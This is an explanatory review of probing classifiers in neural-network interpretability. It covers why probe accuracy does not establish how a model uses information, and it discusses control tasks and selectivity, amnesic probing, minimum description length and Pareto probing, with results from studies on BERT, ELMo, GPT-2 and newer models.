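# What probe accuracy shows about how a model works: control tasks, amnesic probing and later audits

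## What a probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. Researchers mostly use probes to study language models, which predict missing or upcoming words in a text. The property may be grammatical, such as a word's part of speech, or closer to meaning, such as whether a sentence is true. If a probe does well on inputs outside its training data, the network's activity contains some information about the property. Many researchers have also concluded that the network uses this information to produce its output. Since 2019, a series of tests has challenged that conclusion on several grounds.

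Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to about 2015. The first studies trained classifiers on word embeddings, which are fixed lists of numbers that represent words. Later studies examined translation systems, sentence encoders and image models. The parts of these systems aren't labelled with what they represent. To look for tense in a translation network, for example, researchers trained a classifier to predict tense from the network's internal numbers.

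### Reading a subject's number

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) studies whether BERT registers that a subject is singular or plural. BERT is a language model from 2018 that learned by filling in hidden words and is tiny by present standards. One example is "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies". The missing verb is "goes", because the subject is "boy", even though the nearest noun is the plural "keys". BERT succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go".

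BERT processes a sentence in 12 steps, called layers. Each layer produces a vector of 768 numbers for every position in the sentence, and the next layer computes new vectors from these. The numbers are called the model's activations. Researchers also call such a vector a representation when they are referring to the information it carries.

To build the probe, a researcher follows the routine described in Millière's *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024). The researcher collects sentences, labels each subject singular or plural, runs the sentences through BERT, and saves the vector at one position in one layer. The researcher then trains the classifier on some of the labeled vectors and measures its accuracy on the rest. BERT is called frozen because its weights stay fixed throughout.

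The simplest classifier is a linear probe:

$$p(\text{singular} \mid r) = \sigma(\theta^\top r + b)$$

Here $r$ is the 768-number vector, $\theta$ holds one weight for each number, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any value to one between 0 and 1. Geometrically, $\theta$ is a direction in 768-dimensional space. The probe measures how far $r$ lies along that direction and predicts "singular" on one side of a threshold and "plural" on the other.

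A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe puts one or more layers of non-linear units between the vector and the answer, so it can detect combinations of activations that a weighted sum can't. Suppose two activations are each either +1 or −1, and the subject is singular exactly when their signs match. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four sign combinations correctly, while a small MLP can classify all four.

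Decodability, the degree to which a given kind of probe can predict a property from activations, is therefore always relative to the kind of probe. Lasri and colleagues make this explicit by measuring information with respect to a chosen family of probes, such as all linear ones:

$$\text{extractable information} = U_{\text{without}} - U_{\text{with}}$$

Here $U_{\text{without}}$ is the uncertainty about a word's grammatical number that remains for the best predictor in the family when it is given no activations, and $U_{\text{with}}$ is the uncertainty that remains when it is given them. With linear probes, the difference was near its maximum for both nouns and verbs at every layer of BERT, which means the activations removed nearly all the uncertainty.

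A probe's raw accuracy is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on how often the most common label occurs and how well the same probe does with simpler inputs, such as word embeddings. Some researchers also train the probe on a copy of the network with random weights. Probes can decode a good deal from these copies, even though the copies have not been trained.

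### Three steps from accuracy to mechanism

Early papers drew different conclusions from a successful probe. Belinkov finds that accuracy has been used as a proxy for the quality of a representation, for how readable its information is, and sometimes for how the model performs its own task. Conneau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that if a classifier can predict tense from an encoder's output, the encoder stores readable tense information. In the same year, Hupkes and colleagues treated linear probes as a way to find features that the network itself uses.

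The inference from "the probe is accurate" to "this is how the model works" has three steps, and each can fail while the ones before it hold:

1. The representation supplies the answer, and the probe only reads it off.
2. The model uses what the representation carries. In the running example, changing how BERT's activations encode the subject's number changes its preference between "goes" and "go".
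3. Researchers know how the model uses it. They can describe the mechanism, the causal steps by which the number of "boy" enters the computation and reaches the choice of verb.

High probe accuracy may not show that the model's representations supply the information, because the probe itself learns. With enough capacity, it may memorise which words go with which label or work out the answer from surface cues. Pimentel and colleagues, cited by Lasri and colleagues, also showed that under a weak assumption, a model's representations carry as much information as the original sentence. Since the sentence is enough to work out whether its subject is singular or plural, a powerful enough probe could do so from almost any layer. This is one reason why many researchers prefer linear probes. Pimentel and colleagues instead recommended the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate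 of how much information is there. I think linear probes measure how easily a property can be read, while complex probes measure how much information about it is present.

The claim about use can be false even when the representation carries the property, because later layers may never use that information. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model uses it to make predictions, and spurious if only the probe uses it. Even when the model does use the property, a probe's accuracy at a single layer doesn't show how. Their results on BERT, for example, show that number information passes from the noun to its verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly indirectly, through other words in the sentence.

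The tests in the rest of this report address different steps in the argument from probe accuracy to how a model works. Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, train the probe on random labels to check whether it could have learned the task itself instead of reading the property from the model's representations. Two tests from 2021 examine whether the model uses the property. The control datasets of Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy check whether a property becomes decodable even when the model's task doesn't require it, and the amnesic probing of Elazar and colleagues removes the property and measures how the output changes. The later audits by Davies, Mueller and their co-authors examine the interventions used to support claims about use and mechanism.

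Overreach along these steps seems common, though the evidence is not firm. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the causal evidence that interpretability claims need, compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Roughly half the claims could be read as stronger than the methods support, and one recurring pattern was the use of causal-sounding verbs to report probing results. However, a language model made the initial annotations under human oversight, and a verb like "encodes" may just be a habit of the field.

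### The disconnect between probe and model

Belinkov gives the standard formulation of the gap between decodability and use. The original model $f$ maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$, and $f_l(x)$ denotes its activations at layer $l$. The probe $g$ maps $f_l(x)$ to a guess $\hat{z}$ about the property. In the running example, $\hat{y}$ is the missing verb and $\hat{z}$ is the subject's number. Belinkov criticizes "the disconnect between the probing classifier g and the original model f". Once $f$ is trained, the probing experiment uses it only as a source of vectors and no longer involves predicting $y$.

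The accuracy of a probe at layer $l$ does not depend on the layers above it. If every layer of BERT above $l$ were replaced with random weights, BERT could no longer choose between "goes" and "go", but the probe would score exactly the same because its input would not have changed. The probe's accuracy therefore cannot, by itself, be evidence about what the layers above $l$ do.

Probes can also find information that the model uses. Belinkov describes a 2018 experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used the gradients of a number-agreement probe to adjust a recurrent language model's activations. General language modelling hardly changed, but the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement. This intervention, rather than the probe's accuracy, showed that the model used the information the probe had found.

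### Many directions, one accuracy

Joshi and colleagues make the gap more precise. A successful probe establishes that some classifier $g$ in a family $\mathcal{G}$ predicts the concept $c$ from the representation $h$ with error of at most $\epsilon$:

$$\exists\, g \in \mathcal{G}: \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{g(h)=c\}\right] \geq 1-\epsilon$$

A probe's accuracy shows that at least one classifier can predict the property from the model's representations that well. Many probes can reach the same accuracy using different directions, so the accuracy cannot show which direction, if any, the model uses.

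For example, suppose two activations, $a$ and $b$, both equal +1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones. A probe with weights $s$ and $t$ computes $sa + tb$, which equals $(s+t)a$ because the two are equal. Any weights with a positive sum therefore classify every sentence correctly, so a probe that reads only $a$ or only $b$ is perfectly accurate. If the later layers use $a$ but not $b$, the probe on $b$ is still perfectly accurate, even though changing $b$ has no effect on the verb the model predicts. Both probes are also perfectly accurate if the later layers don't use either activation.

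Lasri and colleagues removed encodings of grammatical number from BERT, observed its verb choices, and found that it relies on separate subspaces for nouns and for verbs. Probe accuracy alone might have suggested that the two word classes share a single code for number, because a probe trained on nouns and verbs together also extracted nearly all the information about it.

Work from 2026 reproduces the pattern in larger models, mostly by steering (adding a direction to the activations to change the output). *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) comes closest to demonstrating it directly. It restricts linear probes to directions with a large effect on later computation. The restriction lowers median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but makes the probes substantially better at steering the model. Anyone choosing between the probes by accuracy would therefore pick the unrestricted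 ones, which are the worse guide to the model's behaviour.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain part of the geometry. They study a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within a class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference between the averages. A small one gives a direction that corrects for variation within each class, as a good classifier should. To see why the two differ, let one activation equal number plus topic and another equal topic alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first. It thus puts weight on an activation that has nothing to do with number, because doing so cancels noise.

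Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best directions for steering either matched the best directions for probing or lay further toward the difference between averages. They computed their directions by formula, so the result may not hold for every trained probe.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) analyzes a true/false probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few learned features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for random features. The probe's weights alone did not identify which features mattered to both.

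Failed steering is weaker evidence than these comparisons. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a truth probe scored 1.000 but that adding its direction in small amounts had no effect in two of the experimental arms. A larger amount might have had an effect, and the model might also use the same property through a different direction. The perfect score doesn't help decide between these possibilities.

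### What probes are good for

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how networks compute, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) want researchers to use probing only to generate hypotheses about which components might matter. Probes take less compute than interventions, so scanning layers and positions with them narrows down where to intervene. Hypotheses from probes have also helped engineers design models. Belinkov mentions findings that lower layers handle local features of a text and higher layers global ones, which prompted Cao and colleagues to build a question-answering model whose lower layers process question and passage separately.

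Probe accuracy alone doesn't show how a model works, but it is useful for other purposes. Someone who wants to build a new classifier on top of BERT's activations needs to know what that classifier could extract, and a probe measures this. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) gives a medical example. The probe's confidence on a case had no correlation with the effect of steering on that case (r = −0.002), but the decodable signal could still help decide when the model should abstain from answering. Such uses require the correlation between the activations and the probed property to hold on new data, and it may not. Sharkey and colleagues warn that activations have so many dimensions that spurious correlations are easy to find, and they recommend testing probes on data that differs from the training set.

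Probes can also help to rule out that later layers use a property. Those layers compute only from the activations they receive, and by the data processing inequality no computation can add information about the input that those activations lack. If the subject's number is truly absent from all of a layer's activations, the layers above cannot use it. Lasri and colleagues therefore call extractability a necessary but not sufficient condition for use.

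A failed probe does not show that the information is absent from the activations. In the earlier example of the two matching signs, a linear probe fails even though the activations fully determine the answer and the model's next layer, being non-linear, could recover it. A linear probe's failure rules out little beyond a linearly readable encoding, while an MLP's failure rules out more, provided it had enough training data. The usual advice is to use a weak probe because its success is more informative, but a failure is more informative when the probe is strong.

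A probe's accuracy also depends on which position it reads. In BERT, information about grammatical number starts at the noun and reaches the verb's position only in the middle layers, so a probe at the verb's position in an early layer could fail even though the information is a few words to the left.

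## How control tasks test whether the probe did the work itself

Part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, shows how a probe can memorise labels instead of reading them from the model. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) found in *Pareto Probing* that a lookup table of training labels tags 86% of English words correctly. If a probe can tell from an activation which word it belongs to, it can learn such a table and score well, even if the model computes nothing about grammar.

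Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of this a probe can do. They train the same kind of probe on the same activations a second time, with random labels that only a memorised word list can predict. They call this second task a control task, and the gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. (Researchers also use "selectivity" for how cleanly an intervention hits its target, which is a different measure.)

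### Building a control task

A word type is an entry in the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. For every word type $v$, the researcher draws a label $C(v)$ at random from the labels of the real task. Every token of that type then gets that label, whatever sentence it stands in:

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \big(C(x_1), \ldots, C(x_T)\big)$$

The real task in Hewitt and Liang's experiments had 45 part-of-speech tags. They drew the control labels in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data.

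Take the sentence "They watch the door":

| | They | watch | the | door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | pronoun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | noun | adverb | verb | noun |

In "The watch stopped", the real label of "watch" changes to noun, while its control label is still adverb. English grammar doesn't help predict the control label. A probe can only get "adverb" by recognising the word "watch" and having memorised its label during training.

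The researcher trains one probe on the real labels and another, with the same architecture and settings, on the control labels. Both then face test sentences that were not in the training data. If the real probe gets all four words of a test sentence right and the control probe gets three, selectivity is 100 − 75 = 25 points:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

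Low selectivity means the probe can memorise arbitrary labels about as well as it does the real task, so memorising could explain its success. If selectivity is high, a probe of this kind can't store an arbitrary label for every word, so its success on the real task must rest on regularities in the activations.

Even a perfect memoriser can't reach 100% on a control task. Let $s$ be the share of test tokens whose word type occurred in the training data. The memoriser gets all of these right, because each type has one fixed label. It has no information about the other types, whose labels came from separate random draws. The best it can do there is to guess the most common label, which is right with some probability $c$:

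$$\text{ceiling} = s + (1-s)\,c$$

Suppose the test sentence is "They watch the gate" and "gate" never occurred in training. Three of the four words were seen, so $s$ is 0.75. If the most common label covers 15% of tokens, the ceiling is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 79%. Real test sets contain far fewer unseen words. One of Hewitt and Liang's probes reached 94.1% on the part-of-speech control task, so control accuracies in the low nineties are close to the highest a probe can reach by memorising.

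Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for syntax. In a dependency analysis, each word except the root of the sentence attaches to a parent word. In "They watch the door", "the" attaches to "door", while "They" and "door" attach to "watch", which is the root. The probe has to predict the position of each word's parent. Because sentences differ in length, there is no fixed set of positions to use as labels, so Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word type one of three behaviours with equal probability. The word could attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If "the" is assigned to attach to the first word, its control answer in this sentence is "They". They did not score the root, since it has no parent.

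### What the test found in ELMo

Hewitt and Liang ran these tests on ELMo, a language model from 2018. ELMo computes a vector for each word from its letters, then passes these vectors through two recurrent layers that read the sentence in both directions. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-labelled English sentences with about 950,000 training tokens. The table gives their results for the first recurrent layer. MLP-1 and MLP-2 are MLP probes with one and two hidden layers, and the bilinear probe scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix.

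| Task and probe | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP-1 with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-1 with 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, MLP-2 with 1,000 hidden units | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

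On part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and the large MLP differed by 0.1 points in accuracy but by more than 20 in selectivity. Accuracy alone gave researchers no reason to trust one more than the other. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and by 12 points on the control task, so the large MLP had far more capacity than tagging required.

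The syntax results favor simple probes less clearly. The large MLP-1 learned the arbitrary attachments slightly better than the real ones, so its 92.3% accuracy on the real ones is hard to interpret. But the bilinear probe was three points less accurate, and the MLP-2 still beat it after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both for selectivity (92.8 against 91.0). They concluded that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. Using only the most selective probe would therefore miss that information.

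Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, was the most popular way to constrain a probe at the time. At a moderate setting it made both part-of-speech MLPs less selective (from 4.5 to 4.1 and from 4.2 to 3.4), though it raised the selectivity of the linear probe from 26.0 to 29.8 and of the bilinear probe from 6.6 to 16.7. (The paper's results table gives 16.7 for the bilinear probe with dropout, but its text mistakenly gives that figure for the probe without dropout.) Smaller hidden layers and weight decay, which penalises large weights, worked better. Training on fewer sentences also worked better, but only for part of speech.

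Dropout's failure makes sense because the control task rewards memorising a word list. Researchers use dropout to reduce overfitting, where a network learns details of the training data that don't hold on new data. A memorised word list still works on new data because most of the same words appear again, so there is no particular reason to expect a method that only narrows the gap between training and test accuracy to discourage memorisation.

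Hewitt and Liang also compared ELMo's first and second layers. Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech better from the first layer, and had concluded that it represents them better. The linear probe scored 97.2 on the first layer and 96.6 on the second, but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0 on the first). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored slightly higher because it is closer to the input, which makes word identity easier to read from it.

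This comparison shows that selectivity doesn't depend on the probe alone. Subtracting selectivity from real accuracy gives a control accuracy of 71.2 on the first layer and 65.2 on the second. Real accuracy also fell slightly, so the second layer's higher selectivity comes entirely from the six-point drop in control accuracy. This supports the claim that probes are less able to use word identity in the second layer. It is weaker evidence that the second layer represents parts of speech better.

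The baseline was an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's letter-based word vectors. The linear probe's accuracy on it was 96.3%, almost as high as on ELMo's second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Going by accuracy alone, training would seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer. Selectivity distinguishes the second layer from the baseline, but 20.6 is still high for a network whose recurrent layers had learned nothing, so high selectivity can't show that the layer being probed learned the property.

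### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the question that control tasks set out to answer. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate how much information a representation $R$ carries about a label $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ and $H(T \mid R)$ are the uncertainty about the label without and with the representation, as in Lasri and colleagues' measure, but with no limit on the kind of probe. Nobody can compute the second term directly, but any probe's average loss (which is higher when the probe gives the correct labels lower probability) is at least as large. Subtracting that loss from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. This is why they advise using the strongest probe available and claim that a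 probe learning the task is no different from a representation encoding the property.

They then show that we can learn little about the model from this quantity, because BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about a label as the sentence does. The activations can't add information, and they lose none as long as no two sentences produce the same activations, because one could then in principle recover the sentence from them. The same is true of any untrained network that gives every sentence its own activations.

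If the argument is right, selectivity can't measure whether the information is present, since the answer is always the same. But Pimentel and colleagues accept that representations may differ in how easily a probe can extract the information, and they call for a rigorous definition of that ease. Hewitt and Liang had already written that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. Their results make sense as a rough measure of ease, since a probe with 10 hidden units tags parts of speech almost perfectly but can't store an arbitrary label for each word.

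Pimentel and colleagues also offer an alternative to control tasks. A control function $\mathbf{c}$ leaves the labels alone and strips the representation instead. It takes the activation for a word in its sentence, works out which word it is, and replaces the activation with a fixed vector for that word. What they call the gain is the difference between the uncertainty that remains with the fixed vector and with the full activation:

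$$\mathcal{G} = H(T \mid \mathbf{c}(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The gain measures how much the context adds once the word is known. They estimated it for a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, training 50 MLPs for each estimate and keeping the best. The fixed vectors came from fastText, an older system that gives each word a single vector. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and to 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. On labelling dependency relations, which needs more context, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

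They infer that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a model knows about syntax, because most of the answer can be predicted from the word alone. This weakens the ELMo results more than the mathematics does, since the differences in selectivity were largest for part of speech. The gain can't be negative in theory, yet several estimates were, including −4.2% for Turkish. With limited data, the estimates depend on how well each probe happened to train, so control functions don't remove the probe's influence on the result.

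### Ambiguous words and memorising

Pimentel and colleagues also object to how control tasks treat ambiguous words. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", but a control task gives it the same label everywhere. The task therefore leaves out the cases in which a tagger needs the rest of the sentence to choose a label, and a lookup table with no learned parameters reaches the highest possible accuracy.

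A probe can work out the labels itself without memorising one for each word. The activation for one word may also carry information about the words around it, and a large probe could learn from this that a word after "the" is probably a noun. The control task doesn't measure this ability directly, because control labels depend only on the word itself. High selectivity therefore rules out memorised word labels as the explanation for the probe's accuracy, but it is weaker evidence against other ways the probe could have done the work.

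They also object that the best model for a control task is a pure memoriser, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorising. They ask why memorising should count against a probe, given that learning words is a large part of knowing a language. But a list that the probe memorised from the researcher's labels is no evidence of what ELMo has learned, even if human speakers normally memorise such lists too.

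The complaint is stronger where selectivity lowers accuracy. The drop was about a tenth of a point for part of speech, but for dependency edges, tuning the MLP-1 for selectivity lowered its accuracy from 92.3 to 90.5. Some of that lost accuracy may have reflected real information about syntax.

The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that the large MLP often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the linear probe more often gave the correct singular tag. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name, in a way the model doesn't. Pimentel and colleagues answer that less accurate probes make more errors, and so mislead more often. Neither side tested which distinctions ELMo itself makes, and the probes' errors can't show this.

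### Charging the probe for its complexity

Control tasks use a second set of labels to judge whether a probe is too powerful. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) instead includes the probe's complexity in the score. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. A good probe shortens the message, because a label that the probe predicts with probability $p$ takes only $-\log_2 p$ bits to send. But Bob needs the probe too, so the bits used to send it count towards the total. A probe that has memorised thousands of arbitrary labels predicts them well but takes many bits to send.

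One of their two methods computes both costs explicitly:

$$L = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha)}_{\text{cost of the probe}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}_{\text{log-probability of the labels}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a distribution over probe weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and the KL term measures how far apart the two are. The sum is negative, so subtracting it adds the length of the encoded labels. In the other method, Alice sends a small block of labels instead of the probe, both sides train a probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode a larger block. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. The total code length is large when the probe needs many examples before it predicts well.

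Voita and Titov reran the ELMo experiment using an MLP-2 with 1,000 hidden units, which has very low selectivity. Layer 0 holds the letter-based word vectors. The message lengths are in thousands of bits and were calculated with the first method.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Length, real labels | Length, control labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
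| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

Encoding the labels without any learning would take about 5.2 million bits. On layer 1, the two accuracies are less than six points apart, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits as the real ones. On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, but the real labels still take fewer bits, which shows that the real task has the simpler rule. The second method gave similar figures, and the results were stable across ten probe settings, so researchers don't need to search for a selective probe.

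This also explains why Hewitt and Liang's remedies worked. A small hidden layer limits the probe's complexity as measured by the first method, and a small training set limits it as measured by the second. Under either limit, the probe can still learn a strong regularity but can't memorize an arbitrary list.

The two approaches disagree about ELMo's layers, though. The real labels have the shortest description length with layer 1, at 85 compared with 103 for layer 2, but selectivity is higher for layer 2. Both results can be right, because description length on the real task measures how compactly a probe can encode parts of speech using any information, including word identity, while selectivity subtracts what word identity could have supplied. A claim that one layer represents parts of speech "better" is therefore ambiguous unless the measure is specified.

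*Pareto Probing* agrees with penalising complexity but questions whether a single number can do it. It points out that the penalty on a probe in the first method depends on the distribution $\alpha$, which a researcher can choose to favour some probes over others. It prefers to plot accuracy against complexity for many probes and keep those that no other probe beats on both counts. The resulting curve is called a Pareto frontier.

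Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues keep both axes, probe accuracy and probe complexity, because considering only what very simple probes can extract leads to a result that seems absurd. By that standard, the best representation is a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single one in the slot for the word, which beats BERT even though it contains only the word's identity. When they measured complexity by the size of a linear probe's weight matrix, both one-hot vectors and fastText beat BERT on part of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity.

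They attribute this more to the task than to BERT. When they switched to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the parent of every word in a sentence, BERT clearly outperformed the other representations in English. The area under its frontier was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. It also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, though not in Marathi. No method of accounting for a probe's complexity, including selectivity, can make an easy task informative, because when a word list already gets most of the answers, little is left for the activations to explain.

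One of their complexity measures resembles a control task. They shuffle the labels of individual tokens, so the same word can have different labels in different places, and check how well a probe fits them on its training data. Hewitt and Liang instead give each word type a fixed label and score the probe on new sentences. Fitting shuffled labels tests how much noise a probe can memorize, while the control task tests how well it can learn one kind of shortcut that also works on new text.

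### When the model helps with the control task

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, since the labels are random and no model could have encoded them. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found a case that contradicts this. They had GPT-2 (a 2019 language model) predict the label itself, instead of training a classifier on its activations. The input contained the sentence and the word to be tagged, preceded by 200 trained vectors that served as an instruction. They kept GPT-2's own weights fixed and checked which label it predicted next.

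They judged the method in two ways, and the verdicts conflicted:

| Method | Real task | Control task | Selectivity | Real task, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

Prompting scored 13.14% on the real task with a copy of GPT-2 that had random weights, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag. The two ordinary probes learned a good deal from the same random model. By this test, prompting learns the least on its own. On the control task with the trained model, however, prompting scored 74.48%, the highest of the three, so it ranks last by selectivity.

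The last column explains the conflict. When Li and colleagues ran the control task on the random copy, prompting's accuracy fell to 7.66%, from 74.48% on the trained model, so the trained model had been supplying most of what prompting needed. GPT-2 can't contain the random labels, but it does represent each word's identity, and it is good at linking words to new outputs when instructed to. Control accuracy therefore measures the probe and the model together, as the comparison of ELMo's layers already suggested.

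Selectivity remains useful for comparing two probes that read the same vectors, such as the linear probe and the MLP on ELMo's first layer. It is much less useful for comparing layers or models, and it does not work for a method like prompting, which runs through the whole network. Li and colleagues caution that the instruction vectors in their own method are trained, so they can also learn something from the labels, and that they seem at least to have learned which tag is most common.

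The same problem affects newer comparisons between layers. Aduah and Meyer (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025) built a part-of-speech control task for six languages and ran it on seven language models. Selectivity was low in the early layers, rose through the middle ones and levelled off in the deeper ones. For every language except Igbo, whose language family has little text in the models' training data, it was positive at every layer. Aduah and Meyer interpret the rise as a sign that syntactic information builds up in the middle layers. Part of the rise may occur because word identity is easier to read near the input, which raises control accuracy there and so lowers selectivity. Reporting part-of-speech accuracy and control accuracy separately for each layer would show how much of the rise this explains.

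### Controls for other shortcuts

Hewitt and Liang's control works for tasks in which every word gets its own label. Aduah and Meyer found no obvious way to extend it to names that span several words or to the topic of a whole article, so they compared trained models with random models instead. In most recent work on language models, researchers probe for properties of phrases or whole texts, so they have had to reconsider what a probe might be memorising.

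In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) test whether a model's activations, as it writes out its reasoning, contain what it needs to answer at once. They copy the activation from one step of the reasoning into a second run, in which the model has to answer the same question immediately. They label the activation "recovering" if the second run gives the correct answer and "failed" otherwise. They then use a linear probe to predict the label from the activation. They did this for 25 tasks with two openly available models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

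Word identity is a minor worry here, but position is a serious one. Activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could do well by estimating how far along the reasoning an activation comes from and predicting the success rate at that point. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore tied their control labels to positions:

- In the origin control, all activations at the same position, for example at the fortieth token, get one random label. A probe can learn this only by working out the position, just as it can learn a word-type control only by working out the word.
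- In the within-position control, they collect the real labels at each position and shuffle them among the questions. The fortieth token keeps its true success rate, but the labels no longer say which questions succeeded.

They scored probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random recovering activation above a random failed one, so 0.5 means guessing. These are the averages over the 25 tasks:

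| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control | Selectivity, origin | Selectivity, within-position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 | 0.221 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 | 0.197 | 0.263 |

The within-position control is the more informative of the two. The origin control shows how well a probe can memorise something arbitrary about each position, but not how much that ability would help on the real task. The within-position control keeps the real shortcut and removes everything else, so its score estimates how well a probe can do with the shortcut alone. On Llama, that score is about 0.05 above guessing, far too little to explain 0.836. An equivalent control for part of speech would keep each word's true mix of tags and shuffle them among its occurrences, which would also answer the objection about ambiguous words.

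Within-position selectivity was positive for all 50 combinations of task and model, but a positive value isn't always meaningful. The weakest case is Qwen on a task about judging causes, where the probe scored 0.524 and selectivity was 0.042. The control probe must therefore have scored 0.482, slightly worse than guessing, so the difference is mostly noise.

A control task tests memorising only if its random labels attach to something that recurs in the test data, as words and positions do. Other recent papers use the term without this condition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, omits it when describing control tasks as assigning random labels to inputs. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, gives each question in a test set a fixed random answer letter. The probe never sees its test questions in training,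 so a memorised letter can't help it, and even a huge probe should score near the 25% expected from guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes stay within a fraction of a point of the baseline on each task. In designs like these, selectivity is roughly real-task accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, which is useful to know but doesn't show whether the probe is too powerful.

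Even so, such a control can expose a misleading score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether a decoder could read the answers to questions about the colour of objects from a model's activations. It counted a success whenever the right answer was among the decoder's ten best guesses, although there were only about eight colours. On one Llama model the decoder scored 0.824, below the control's 0.882. The decoder had probably learned which answers are common. All six models failed the same check on this task.

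Splitting the data so that the training and test sets share no short word sequences can also partly replace a control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a control probe can score high by memorising words that appear in both sets. When the sets share no short sequences, memorising those sequences helps neither the control probe nor the real one, so a good score on the real task can't come from doing so.

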